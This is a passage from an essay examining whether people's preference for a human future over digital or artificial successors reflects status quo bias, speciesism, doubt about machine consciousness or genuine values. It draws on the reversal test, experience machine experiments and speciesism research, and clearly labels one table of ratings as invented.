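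Many people would change the traits at the bottom of the list if they could. They would like better memories, quicker reflexes and less need for sleep, at least if a pill could provide them. Ageing probably belongs here too. A minority would miss it, but about two-thirds of Americans would rather not grow old if they were also offered good health and a way to opt out.

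## Do these preferences reflect values or only a liking for the familiar?

People want to keep much that they already have, including their own level of kindness, their particular families, and human beings in charge. These things may appeal to them because they are good, or only because they are familiar. If people would defend whatever way of life they were born into, as Huxley's citizens do, their defence of this one is weak evidence that it is worth keeping.

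Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count a preference for the present state of affairs as status quo bias only if it is *inappropriate*. Their evidence includes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the other group's service. Unless the two groups had opposite tastes, many customers were choosing whatever they were used to.

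In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then offered to swap. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have preferred the other one, but roughly 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't treat this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have become fond of their mugs, and fondness isn't a mistake. Similarly, a woman who won't exchange her husband for a slightly better one isn't making a mistake. People who favour the present in a survey could be attached to it, or they could falsely believe that it is best.

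### The reversal test

When someone rejects a change in some quantity, Bostrom and Ord ask what that person thinks of a change in the opposite direction. If both changes seem bad, the person is claiming that the present amount is better than any amount near it. That would be quite a coincidence, since most quantities can take many values and only a few of those can be better than the values around them. So the person needs to explain why the present amount is one of those few, and if no explanation is available, we should suspect status quo bias.

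Most Americans in the Pew poll didn't want a treatment that would let them live to 120, and presumably very few would want one that ended their lives at 60. Bostrom and Ord found an example of this pair of opinions in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether medicine had already gone too far. It said that it wouldn't favour shortening lives and didn't think the present lifespan ideal, but it never explained why lengthening lives would be worse than leaving them as they are.

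A preference for the present lifespan could have several explanations, some much better than others. Natural selection favours leaving descendants rather than living well, and it acted in conditions very unlike ours, so there is little reason to think it gave us the right lifespan. Some of the Afterlives participants thought that life has value because it ends. That is an objection to immortality but not to a few more decades, since a life of 120 years also ends. Boredom is a reason to stop at the present lifespan only if it sets in at around 80, and many people are bored at 40 or busy at 90.

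Fear of illness probably put many people off living to 120, and it is a better explanation than a liking for the familiar. Someone who refuses forty extra years in a nursing home would be glad to have fewer years of illness, so their refusal isn't a defence of the present lifespan.

Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the optimum. For example, 80 years could be too short a life and 5,000 years too long. The test therefore most strongly challenges somebody who refuses to live to 85, and only weakly challenges somebody who refuses to live forever.

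The reversal test also works only for things that come in degrees. Being born doesn't, and neither does the choice between a human poet and a digital one. Kindness does, and the people who turned down a kindness pill would almost certainly have refused one that made them less kind. Their defence is that a big enough change would turn them into someone else. Bostrom and Ord reply, in their discussion of intelligence, that children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. That seems right for slow changes but is less convincing for a pill, because an adult, unlike a small child, has a settled character to lose.

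### The double reversal test

People who fail the first test can still say that any change is costly or risky, so it's best to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test for them. Their main example is a poison that lowers intelligence, but they suggest a version about healthy lifespan, which goes like this with invented numbers:

1. People stay healthy until 75 on average. A pollutant that nobody can remove is about to make them age faster, so that they will stay healthy only until 60.
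2. Doctors have a safe, permanent treatment that slows ageing just enough to restore the lost fifteen years. Should people take it?
3. Many years later the pollutant is about to disappear. The treatment still works, so people will now stay healthy until 90.
4. Should they take up heavy smoking to get back to 75?

Almost everyone would accept the treatment, and hardly anyone would recommend the cigarettes. But people could have had the same outcome, a population that stays healthy until 90, by taking the treatment when there was no pollutant. If that outcome is good at the end of the story, it is hard to see why it would be bad today. The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the present number of years or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. People intervene in the second step to keep the number the same, but in the fourth they would have to poison themselves to do so.

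Bostrom and Ord think that the final judgement already takes account of transition costs and risk. They are mostly right about the costs, since pension funds would struggle to support healthy 90-year-olds whatever had kept them healthy. They are less convincing about risk, because by the fourth step people have lived with the treatment for decades and know what it does, whereas someone offered it today does not.

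Smoking also makes the last question too easy, because it would make people ill as well as shorten their lives. It would be fairer to offer a pill that brings the healthy lifespan back to 75 without causing illness. A few people might take it, perhaps because they believe God intended a certain span. They would pass the test, and their preference would be a value rather than a bias, whether or not their belief is true.

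### The experience machine

Experiments on the experience machine, an imaginary device that could give you any experience you wanted, come closer to separating values from habit. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's original 1974 version, you would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel.

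Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. But they all thought they were already in reality, so they may just have preferred to stay where they were.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the question round. He asked students to imagine being told that their whole lives so far had taken place inside the machine, and that they could now unplug. Different groups got different information about the real life that awaited them. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

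| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have been living, whether it is virtual or real. The 13% figure is the most likely to be quoted on its own, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, but it is the least informative, because a person can value reality a great deal and still prefer the machine to prison. The other two figures are better evidence. About half the students would have stayed in the machine, even when a life of luxury was waiting outside, but only 16% of Weijers' students would have entered it.

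However, each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single person. De Brigard also didn't ask his own students Nozick's original question, so comparing his results with the 16% means comparing different samples.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Neither option is his status quo, and respondents had to say what would be best for Boris, not for themselves. This time 55% chose the machine.

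Versions that Weijers tested in between suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the rise from 16% to 55%. According to his slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounted for about 16 points, deciding for a stranger for another 12, and removing the status quo for 12 more. The irrelevant features matter because people often don't accept the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as a fear that it would break down. Philosophers seem no better at accepting the terms. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made errors of imagination of this general kind, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

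Boris's two lives also differ in how pleasant they are, and someone might value reality but still think it's worth giving up for vastly more happiness. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If the others had been indifferent, about half of them should have chosen the machine. So people seem to value reality for its own sake, but many would trade it for enough happiness.

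### Real relationships or one's present life?

People's reasons for refusing the machine matter for a human-centred future. They might want contact with the physical world, contact with other people, or just the life they have now. The experiments only partly separate these reasons.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive ways of getting the same pleasure. In their study, 29% accepted the machine, while 53% accepted an "experience pill" that made life feel better without replacing the world around them. More people may have accepted the pill because someone who takes it can still go home to a real family. But a pill is also much more familiar than a tank with electrodes, and the experiment changed familiarity and contact with the real world at the same time.

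To test the role of relationships, Weijers asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should. He gave another 101 people the same offer but told them that all their family, friends and dependants had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the respondent chose. Of this group, 68% thought they should accept. About a quarter of respondents therefore seem to have valued staying in reality mainly because of the people they knew there.

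This fits the Afterlives participants' wish to be there for loved ones. But a respondent whose whole family has left has also lost most of their present life, so the experiment can't show whether they would miss real relationships in general or only the ones they were used to. The family's decision might also have reassured some respondents that the machine was a good idea.

The same difficulty affects De Brigard's study. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that unplugging would mean losing everyone you had ever known. In one version, De Brigard told students that life outside was not at all like their life so far, and 59% chose to stay, compared with 46% of those who were told nothing about life outside. Some of those who stayed may have been so attached to familiar people that they remained loyal to them even though, in the story, those people had never existed.

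A better experiment would use a shared machine, in which real people met in a simulated world. Researchers could ask some participants to choose between entering it with their families and staying in reality among strangers. Others would face the reverse choice, with strangers in the machine and their families in reality. If participants mostly chose to be with their families, this would show that they cared more about particular people than about physical reality. The choice is also closer to the one that uploading might present. People who refuse to spend their lives alone with simulations might still accept a digital world full of people they love.

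### Does the pace of change matter, or who changes?

Robin Hanson suspects that many people who worry about AI are attached to the rate of change they grew up with. He recorded conversations with 13 such people and asked why they would treat AI descendants differently from biological ones. Most accepted that biological descendants usually gain power over earlier generations, win conflicts with them and change their values, but most objected to AIs doing the same.

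They gave three main reasons: AIs might not be conscious, their values might drift further than ours because DNA holds some of ours in place, and society would change too fast. Hanson answers the second by arguing that we got most of the values we cherish from culture, which we can also pass on to AIs. On the third, he observes that the same people are glad society changes much faster now than it used to, and even hope to live long enough to meet later generations with very different values.

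Hanson then cites an informal poll on X about a technology that would produce human adults in two years instead of twenty and so make social change ten times faster. Only about 14% of respondents minded. He infers that speed isn't people's real objection to AI, and that those who mention it are assuming that biological humans are special.

The poll can't support much of this. People choose whether to answer polls on X, so those who do are unlikely to resemble the public. The respondents were also not the 13 people Hanson interviewed, who might all have been in the 14%. Some voters may have been thinking of fewer years of childcare and school fees rather than a society that changes greatly every few years. A two-year childhood also might not speed up social change tenfold, since older adults would still own the houses and run the government. Even a tenfold increase is far below the thousandfold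 speeds that Shulman and Bostrom expect of digital minds.

Even a perfect poll wouldn't establish Hanson's conclusion, because people can sincerely object to something for a reason that matters only in combination with another. A passenger may be happy with a fast driver she trusts and with a slow driver she doesn't, yet sincerely complain about speed when she doesn't trust a fast driver. Likewise, people who are unsure whether AIs will share their values have a special reason to fear rapid change, since they would have less time to notice and correct a mistake. But they may assume that children who grew up in two years would turn out much like other children.

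To test Hanson's suspicion properly, researchers would have to describe to participants two sets of descendants, one biological and one digital, who were equally conscious and whose values had changed equally far and equally fast. If participants still preferred the biological set, the speed of change couldn't explain why.

Hanson's other point is stronger. Someone who thinks change should be neither faster nor slower is claiming that today's pace is the best one, so the reversal test applies. They might answer that courts and schools need time to adapt, but if these institutions are already failing to keep up, that would be a reason to slow down.

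### When the strange becomes ordinary

If people dislike something only because it is unfamiliar, they should stop disliking it once they are used to it. For example, many commentators were alarmed in 1978 when Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF is now routine, and most people who know a child conceived this way aren't troubled by it. So first reactions to a new way of making people can be a poor guide to what people will think a generation later.

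But besides getting used to IVF, people learned that the children were healthy and that their parents loved them, both of which reasonable critics had doubted. IVF also left most of the human way of life unchanged. It gave couples an ordinary baby to bring up in the ordinary way, so people's acceptance of it shows little about whether they would come to accept a world without babies.

It is also a case chosen because it turned out well. Most people still object to cloning a human being, although cloned mammals have existed since the 1990s. Eugenic sterilisation was once respectable in many countries and is now notorious. People could never get used to human extinction, because nobody would be left.

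Virtual reality may be the next test of whether people reject the experience machine only because it is unfamiliar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that as the technology becomes less exotic, most people may one day stop preferring reality to the machine. Weijers found that people who were more interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, though he warned that he had tested many possible predictors and hadn't yet corrected for this. Among his 2018 respondents, 42% were willing to accept the machine, compared with 16% of his students in 2012. But they were a different group answering a differently worded question, so this isn't evidence of a trend.

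### Keeping valuable things because they exist

Bostrom and Ord assume that if we reject an improvement, we must have misjudged how good it is. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it.

Suppose a developer offers to knock down a twelfth-century church and put up a building that every architect agrees is finer. Cohen thinks we can have good reason to refuse. We may value the church as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of beauty it contains. Some of us may also value it because of a personal connection, such as having been married there. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear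 that his bias towards keeping what exists isn't absolute, so a good enough replacement could still justify knocking the church down.

This is a real answer to the reversal test. People can want to keep the church without thinking it is exactly the right height. In the same way, someone who objects to replacing humanity with happier successors may agree that the successors' lives would be better. Their objection is that humanity is valuable in itself, not only for the happiness it contains, so more happiness isn't enough reason to replace it.

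Cohen's argument gives much less support to someone who refuses a longer life, since living to 120 destroys nothing of this kind. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, find no sweeping objection to enhancement in his argument. They think his view may even support enhancements that preserve people's valuable features, but may also limit how we should enhance ourselves.

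Without radical life extension, everyone alive today will be dead long before the year 3000, whoever inherits the world. A conservative about the distant future must therefore want to keep something that outlasts individuals, such as the species or a practice like writing poetry. If digital minds replaced us and built a valuable civilisation, a follower of Cohen living among them would have the same kind of reason to preserve it.

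Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the reason to conserve on our attachment to the things that make up our lives, which is painful to break. This explains why it would be wrong to force a new way of life on people who love the old one, but it protects the human way of life much less in the long run, because people who had never known it wouldn't miss it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. On that account, human civilisation's history adds to its value, but a sufficiently good replacement could still be worth more.

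### Caution without bias

People can also oppose a change without being attached to the present, because changing takes money and effort. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system, which is better than the American one but may not be worth the trouble of adopting. They also admit that making everyone four inches taller would probably not be worthwhile, since we would have to redesign cars and doorways for little benefit. But the burden of a transition usually falls only once, while the benefits of a better state can continue indefinitely, so that burden is a weak reason to reject a much better future forever.

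Irreversible loss is more serious. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. They imagine our ape-like ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, without being able to foresee music or poetry. The example is a reminder that a change can turn out better than anyone expects, but their rule leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

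Suppose that handing the world to artificial successors has a 60% chance of making things better by 10 units and a 40% chance of making them worse by 10. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so by Bostrom and Ord's rule we should go ahead. Now suppose that we could find out which outcome would occur by waiting a century, but would lose 1 unit by doing so. We would then make the change only if it was good, and the expected gain would be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so waiting is better than going ahead now. But if we could easily undo the change, we might do better still by trying it now and reversing it if it made things worse.

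Someone who reasons like this isn't showing status quo bias, and should be willing to change course when there is evidence. Many respondents who told pollsters that they wanted to slow AI down but not stop it may have reasoned similarly.

But waiting can have irreversible effects too. If we delay a treatment for ageing by a century, everyone who dies of old age in the meantime loses the chance to use it. Caution is therefore a much better argument against hurrying to replace humanity than against letting people live longer.

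## How much of the preference comes from speciesism?

When Page called Musk a speciesist, he meant that Musk favoured humans simply because they were human. If speciesism explains most people's preference for a human future, they would keep rejecting digital minds even after learning that those minds were conscious, kind and fond of poetry. Psychologists have only recently begun to study speciesism towards machines, so the best evidence comes from research on people's attitudes to animals.

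### Measuring speciesism

The most direct way to measure speciesism is a questionnaire called the Speciesism Scale. To build it, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, gave 27 statements to 1,108 Americans and kept six that captured a single attitude well. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is that animals always matter less, morally, than humans, and another is that people may use animals in any way they like. Three more are that it is acceptable to use animals in circuses, to trade them as possessions, and to do medical experiments on them that nobody would do on a human. The sixth is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and agreeing with it lowers a person's speciesism score.

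The average score was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint. When 333 people took the test again after four weeks, their two scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Speciesism therefore seems to be a settled attitude, though four weeks isn't very long.

Caviola and colleagues also gave 242 people the scale along with questionnaires about other attitudes:

| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism |
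|---|---|
| Support for some social groups ranking above others | 0.42 |
| Sexism | 0.41 |
| Racism | 0.32 |
| Political conservatism | 0.25 |
| Tendency to justify the existing society | 0.25 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 |

The researchers conclude that speciesism is psychologically a prejudice like the others, which doesn't settle whether it is wrong. But the links with other prejudices are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in speciesism account for only about a tenth of the differences in racism, so plenty of speciesists aren't racist. The link with racism also disappeared once the researchers controlled for support for social hierarchy, which suggests that people who are comfortable ranking groups rank both races and species. Speciesism was also linked to justifying the existing society, so a high score may include some status quo bias.

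The scale doesn't measure why people rank animals lower. Someone who agrees that animals always matter less might do so because she thinks their minds are simpler, and she might give an equally clever animal the same weight as a human. To find out, researchers have to describe such an animal and ask her.

### Species or mental capacity?

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people favour humans because of their species or their mental abilities, in six studies with 2,217 participants in total. In one study, 253 Americans considered a human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease and enough medicine for only one. Each patient was described as having the mental abilities of an animal, a typical human, or a being well beyond any human. Participants could favour either patient or say that saving either was equally right.

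Another study, with 559 Americans, replaced the chimpanzee with a monkey or a member of an imaginary alien species, the Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans were as mentally advanced as humans, and others that they had only basic abilities. Individual humans, monkeys and Atlans could all be advanced or basic, regardless of what was typical of their species.

| Choice | Human first | Either, or flip a coin | Non-human first |
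|---|---|---|---|
| Human more capable than chimpanzee | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Human and chimpanzee equally capable | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Chimpanzee more capable than human | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human or Atlan (typical Atlans advanced) | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Human or Atlan (typical Atlans basic) | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Human or monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

(The last three rows average over pairs with different abilities.)

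Both species and mental capacity influenced people's choices, but species had the stronger influence. The three chimpanzee rows differ, which they wouldn't if people cared only about species. But if people cared only about mental capacity, nearly everyone would have been indifferent between equals and would have saved the more capable chimpanzee. Instead, people favoured the human by almost two to one even when the chimpanzee was cleverer.

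People might have favoured the human because they didn't believe a chimpanzee could be as mentally capable as described. In a similar study, the researchers therefore asked participants to rate the patients' mental capacities, and excluded 41 who rated the chimpanzees lower than humans described as their equals. Of the remaining 250, 78% still favoured the human over an equally capable chimpanzee. The pattern was the same with the 41 included.

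Participants favoured the Atlans much more than the monkeys, and a preference for *Homo sapiens* can't explain the difference because neither species is human. On average, participants had no preference between an Atlan with advanced abilities and a human with basic ones. Perhaps people are used to ranking monkeys below themselves but not aliens, or perhaps they pictured the Atlans as people in costumes. Either way, many people who put humans ahead of every animal they know might be fairly generous to an unfamiliar intelligent species.

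Favouring one's own species can also mean two things. Caviola and colleagues described a rescuer who had to decide whether to feed trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees, and told some participants that the rescuer was itself a chimpanzee. Many thought that every rescuer should help its own kind, a view the researchers call *species-relativism*. It resembles loyalty to a family or a country. Others showed some tendency towards *species-absolutism*, the view that humans are worth more whoever is choosing. A relativist could accept that artificial successors may favour each other as we favour ourselves, whereas an absolutist would expect them to put humans first.

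These participants were all choosing whom to rescue, which is different from choosing who should live in the distant future. Someone who would save a human stranger before an Atlan might still be delighted for Atlans to live on Earth after the last human has died of natural causes. The dilemmas measure how people share scarce medicine or food, so they are most relevant to futures in which humans and digital minds compete for resources.

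### Are people born speciesist?

Adults put humans first much more strongly than children do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, a mix of adults and children aged 5 to 9, which of two sinking boats to save. One boat held humans and the other held up to a hundred dogs or pigs, and respondents could also answer that they couldn't decide (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Speciesism in AI*).

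Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human.

 

This suggests that people learn much of the adult priority as they grow up. It doesn't show that the adults are wrong, since people also learn things that are true, such as arithmetic. The children also preferred some species to others, ranking dogs above pigs. Children may be more generous than adults to machines too. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, cites emerging evidence that children may think robots have moral standing.

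AI models seem to weigh species differently from how people do. Jotautaitė and colleagues put similar dilemmas to seven language models, all since superseded. The models showed no preference between a human and an equally capable animal, and tended to favour the animal if it was more capable. Yet they chose to save one human over many ordinary animals more often than people do. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity rather than species. If artificial successors did the same and were far more capable than we are, they would have little reason to put humans first.

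### An ant and an artificial human

The blogger mvaleadvocate claims, in a section heading of *AI Prejudice is on the Rise*, that an ant gets more consideration than an artificial human. The claim is based on Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a set of experiments with 3,455 participants. But Ladak and Caviola asked participants to what extent various beings have real feelings, not how much those beings' interests should count.

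Caviola described the main experiment to PRISM. More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in 2100 and having an hour-long video call with Emma, a warm and slightly shy new colleague, who turns out to be an AI. They then rated her feelings from 0 to 100. By Caviola's rough recollection, a human scored close to 100, a chimpanzee a little less, an ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Six groups read different versions of the story, most of which added a detail to the one before:

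| What participants learned about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She looks and behaves like a human | Just above ChatGPT |
| All the experts agree that she is conscious | Higher, but well below the ant |
| You talk every day for a year and become close | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| She has a lifelike robot body | Level with the ant |
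| She is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips, one by one | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The last version is almost the same as More's example of gradual replacement. A functionalist should give this Emma the same rating as any other human, but the average rating was far from that. Participants were split on the more advanced versions of Emma, however, with many giving very low ratings and many others giving very high ones.

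These results show that people doubt machines can feel. That doubt is neither speciesism nor substrate bias, because someone who agrees with Seth that consciousness depends on life could rate Emma at zero and still be willing to treat her as an equal if she did feel something.

Another study asked about feelings and moral weight together. A nationally representative sample of 400 Americans read about simulated humans with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological ones. Chimpanzees, they read, had that capacity too. Participants then compared each with a typical human, who counted as 100:

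| Average rating | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57 | 77 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87 | 54 |
| How bad it is to harm one | 84 | 44 |

The researchers think doubt about sentience is the main reason digital humans did so badly. Their figures only partly support this. Across all answers, each extra point for capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 extra points for the badness of harm. The 34-point gap in capacity to suffer would then account for about 22 points of the 40-point gap in harm. The other 18 points could be substrate bias, but they could also come from imprecise ratings, so 18 points is only a rough upper limit on the bias.

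Whatever the cause, these opinions changed easily. After a short conversation in which an AI model argued for the moral status of digital humans, the average harm rating rose from 44 to 57. Some participants may just have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

People also treat machines better than their stated beliefs would suggest. In a game that Caviola described to PRISM, participants could earn an extra five cents in each of three rounds by pressing a button that made an AI beg them to stop. Most were nearly certain that the AI felt nothing, yet on average participants pressed the button in only 1.4 of the three rounds. Many said they didn't want to be the kind of person who would press it, though the small reward also gave them little incentive to.

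### Is doubt sometimes an excuse?

Doubt about machine consciousness may itself come from bias. People who eat meat tend to play down the minds of the animals they eat, and *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do the same to robots. Participants considered imaginary robots that were indistinguishable from humans in looks and behaviour.

In one experiment, 204 people saw a photograph of either a human or a present-day robot. The researchers told some of those who saw the human that it was an advanced robot. This group expected to feel less comfortable with it than people who were told the same face was human, but more comfortable than people who saw the present-day robot. Later experiments traced the discomfort to a belief that robots lack hard-to-observe qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, and traced that belief to the fact that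 robots aren't biological.

The last experiment provides the best evidence of excuse-making. Participants cared less about robots described as workers in hazardous environments, and thought them less able to understand that they were being harmed. A dangerous job is no evidence about what a robot can understand, so participants seem to have adjusted their beliefs to suit how the robots were used. If this happens on a large scale, people who profit from digital workers will be poor judges of whether those workers suffer.

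De Freitas and colleagues call the bias speciesism because the robots aren't members of *Homo sapiens*. But their own results point to biology, which humans share with every animal, so "substrate bias" may be the better name. Comparing reactions to four kinds of being would separate the two biases:

| | Living tissue | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| **Human or of human origin** | Ordinary human | Uploaded human |
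| **Not human** | Intelligent alien | AI built from scratch |

People with only a substrate bias would treat the alien like a human and the upload like any other machine. People who were only speciesist would reject the alien and the AI equally, and their view of the upload would depend on whether it counts as human. The Atlans' fairly good results and Emma's poor ones suggest that living tissue matters a great deal, at least to whether people believe something has a mind. But nobody in those studies compared an alien with Emma on the same question.

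### Five explanations for wanting a human future

Someone who prefers a human future might be favouring their species, being loyal to their kin, doubting that machines are conscious, fearing harm, or valuing particular traits such as love and creativity. If only one of these mattered, people would rate the five futures like this:

| Explanation | Continued human life | Enhanced humans | Uploaded humans | Humans beside digital minds | Artificial successors alone |
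|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | High | High, until they are a new species | Low, unless uploads count as human | High, if humans come first | Low, however good their lives |
| Kinship and loyalty | High | High: they are our descendants | High, if they are still our relatives | High, if our families do well | Low, unless they seem like our children |
| Doubt about consciousness | High | High, while their brains are alive | Low | About the same as continued human life | Very low |
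| Fear of harm | High | Lower, if they could dominate everyone else | Depends on whether anyone is forced | Low, unless humans are safe | Low, unless humans die out peacefully |
| Valuing particular traits | Depends on the traits | Depends on the traits | High, if they still love and make art | High, if the traits survive | High, if successors have the traits |

Loyalty is easy to confuse with speciesism. A woman who leaves her house to her nephew needn't think nephews are better than other people. She would presumably still leave it to him if he had uploaded himself, whereas a strict speciesist might not. The Afterlives participants seem more like this woman, since their favourite feature of uploading was being there for loved ones.

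Doubt that machines can feel and fear of what they might do lead to opposite opinions about sharing the world with digital minds. People who are sure that machines feel nothing can see them as useful appliances and needn't object to living alongside billions of them. People who fear machines may find that future the most alarming of all, because humans could lose a war to the machines. Fear probably explains much of what people tell pollsters about control, since most of Blue Rose's respondents expected such machines to be harmful.

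Someone who rejects a future because of what its human inhabitants are like must value particular traits. Many readers find Huxley's World State horrible, even though it is full of humans. People's attachment to kindness and to their families also suggests that traits matter to them, but researchers have rarely asked whether people would prefer a future of loving machines or one of humans who don't love.

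### A survey that could separate them

A *factorial survey* could separate the explanations. Researchers write short descriptions of imaginary situations, vary several features independently, and ask people to rate each description. Here the features could be:

- who lives in the future: biological humans, uploaded humans, intelligent non-humans of flesh and blood, or AIs built from scratch
- whether they are certainly conscious, or nobody knows
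- whether they remember us as their forebears, or know nothing about us
- whether everyone alive today is safe during the change, or in danger
- whether love and art survive

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 descriptions. Eight of them present it as doubtful that biological humans are conscious, which makes little sense, so 56 remain. If 1,000 people each rated eight, every description would get about 143 ratings. Futures in which humans live beside digital minds would need a separate set of descriptions, with an added feature for who holds power.

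The ratings below, from 0 (terrible) to 100 (wonderful), are invented:

| | Who lives there | Conscious? | Remember us? | People today safe? | Love and art? | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biological humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 |
| B | Flesh-and-blood non-humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| C | AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| D | AIs | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | 54 |
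| E | AIs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 69 |
| F | AIs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 59 |
| G | AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 54 |
| H | Biological humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 70 |
| I | AIs | Unknown | No | No | No | 14 |

The size of each effect is the gap between two rows of the table that differ in one feature. A and B differ only in species, so speciesism lowers the non-humans' score by 10 points. B and C differ in what the beings are made of, so substrate bias accounts for 6 points. Comparing C with each of the next four rows gives 20 points for doubt about consciousness, 5 for the lost connection with us, 15 for danger and 20 for the loss of love and art.

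An ordinary poll question about AI replacing humanity might lead people to compare I with A. The gap between them is 76 points, and speciesism accounts for only 10 of those, or about 13%. These people would prefer AIs who love and make art (C) to humans who don't (H), but a pollster who saw only the 76-point gap might wrongly conclude that they were deeply speciesist. The invented effects here simply add together, but real ones might not. For instance, people might care whether love survives only if they believe that somebody feels it.

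Participants would also have to believe what they read, and Emma's ratings show that many wouldn't. The researchers could ask them afterwards whether the AIs in the story really had feelings, and report the results with and without the people who said no. To find out how much of the doubt is an excuse, the researchers could tell half the participants to imagine living comfortably off the AIs' work. If that half were less likely to believe the AIs had feelings, self-interest would be the likely reason.

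*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment that used a similar method to study attitudes to individual machines. People judged AIs that differed in several features at once, including how independently they could act. Related work has found that people give more moral consideration to AIs that seem more humanlike, and that the capacities Haslam would assign to human nature increase that consideration more than those he calls uniquely human.

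None of the studies described so far has done this for long-term futures, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Tegmark's online survey came closest in subject, but its twelve scenarios differ in many ways at once. Someone who disliked the "Descendants" scenario might have objected to human extinction or to the loss of control, or might have suspected that the humans who took pride in their AI successors had been tricked.

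## Is it wrong to favour a human future?

It is not necessarily wrong for people to favour their own species. Philosophers have mostly debated this in relation to animals, but digital minds make the question harder. Someone who saves a human before a pig can usually argue that the human has more to lose, but that argument doesn't justify saving a human before a digital mind that loves, reasons and plans as well as any human.

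### The case against favouring humans

The argument for being indifferent between human and non-human futures goes roughly like this:

1. Equal interests count equally, whoever has them.
2. A being's species and the material of its mind are not morally relevant in themselves.
3. How good a future is depends only on how well the lives in it go.
4. So a future of flourishing non-human minds is no worse than a human future in which lives go equally well.

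Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* made the principle of equal consideration of interests famous. The principle forbids us to discount a pain because of who feels it. It doesn't require us to treat everyone alike, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Singer applies the principle to machines too. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he is among the philosophers who think a sentient AI should have a moral status at least similar to that of animals, and perhaps close to that of most humans.

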